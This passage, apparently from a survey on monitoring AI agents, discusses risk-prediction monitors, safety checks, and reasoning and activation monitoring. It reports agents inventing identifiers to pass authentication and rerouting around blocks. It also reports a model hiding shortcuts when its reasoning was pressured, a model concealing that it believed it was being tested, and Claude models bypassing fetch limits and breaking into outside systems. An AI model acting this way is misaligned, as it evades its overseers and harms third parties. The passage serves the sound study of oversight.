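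A monitor can give earlier warning by using past runs to estimate how likely the current run is to end in harm. This works only if harmful runs look different from safe ones before the harm occurs. With the backup agent that acts when one colour leads by two, every run ends with the same lead, so the predicted risk stays at 1 in 82 from the start until the agent acts. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 5% would therefore miss every loss. Lowering the threshold to 1% would stop every run.

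Blocking an unsafe action can help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested fixed checks on a benchmark that allows agents to break company policy and grades them on the final state of the system. Agents completed more tasks with the checks, because some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. Likewise, if a check stops the backup agent from deleting too early, the agent can still take another reading.

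However, an agent may respond less helpfully. In tests on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, some agents invented user identifiers that got them through an authentication check, or found another unsafe route after the monitor had blocked the direct one. The survey concludes that blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the task ends safely. An identifier supplied by the agent is also weak evidence of who the customer is. A login record that the agent can't write to would give the monitor stronger evidence.

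### Written reasoning as an observation

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor can read this reasoning as an additional observation of a hidden state, namely what the model is trying to do. Unlike a status light, this channel can change during training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions. Over the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, where a shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

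Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

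To see what this does to a monitor, suppose that 10% of solutions use a shortcut and that honest solutions never mention one. At the start of training, a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut still uses one with probability

(0.1 × 0.112) / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) = 0.012

By the end, the probability has tripled to 0.039, though silence is still some evidence of honesty. In Wan and colleagues' terms, δ falls from 0.888 to 0.636, so the smallest possible sum of the monitor's two error rates rises from 0.112 to 0.364.

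The results on γ-observable sensors assume that γ stays fixed, but here training made the channel less informative. A certifier who measured a monitor's error rates before such training could not rely on them afterwards. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

Even without such pressure, written reasoning can become less informative if models need it less. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

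### Reading a model's internal activity

An alternative is to observe the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses two language models to translate activations into ordinary language. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activation.

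This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true when read as ordinary English. In principle, the two models could use "the sky is clear" to mean "there is no backup" and still reconstruct the activation perfectly. But both start as copies of the model under study, which already uses words in the normal way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed examples with independent methods.

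In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety when the model believes it is being tested. In another test, automated investigators with the tool did better than those without it at finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

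Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. An engineer would need to know a tool's error rates to use it in a certificate. Deliberately misaligned models can help estimate those rates, since researchers know what is wrong with them, but a problem that arises by accident may look different inside the model.

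### Harmful actions that come to light late

Reports from AI companies show how these limits affect agents in use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
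- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

The last item illustrates a gap in observation. A filter that checks web addresses can't determine where a shortened link leads from the address alone. The filter could follow the link first and check the destination, which would take an extra request.

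Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skills. The test instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The instructions would have been the same in an actual simulation, where breaking into a server would have been harmless. A record of network traffic kept outside the test environment could have shown which situation the models were in.

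Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, when staff were preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was in another set of transcripts with internet access that Anthropic had overlooked, so a better detector applied to the same 141,000 would have missed it too.

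Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is useful evidence that such incidents are rare, but four cases are too few to estimate reliably how many the search would miss. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time, if its errors are independent. The four cases were also alike, because all came from tests built by the same outside company, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

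Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for future tests that monitors a run for attempts to escape the test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier acts as a shield, but it relies on learned judgement instead of a proof, so its protection depends on how often it is wrong. As described, it also covers only some kinds of harm. For example, submitting a sensitive form on a website that the model had permission to visit would involve neither an escape nor unexpected access.
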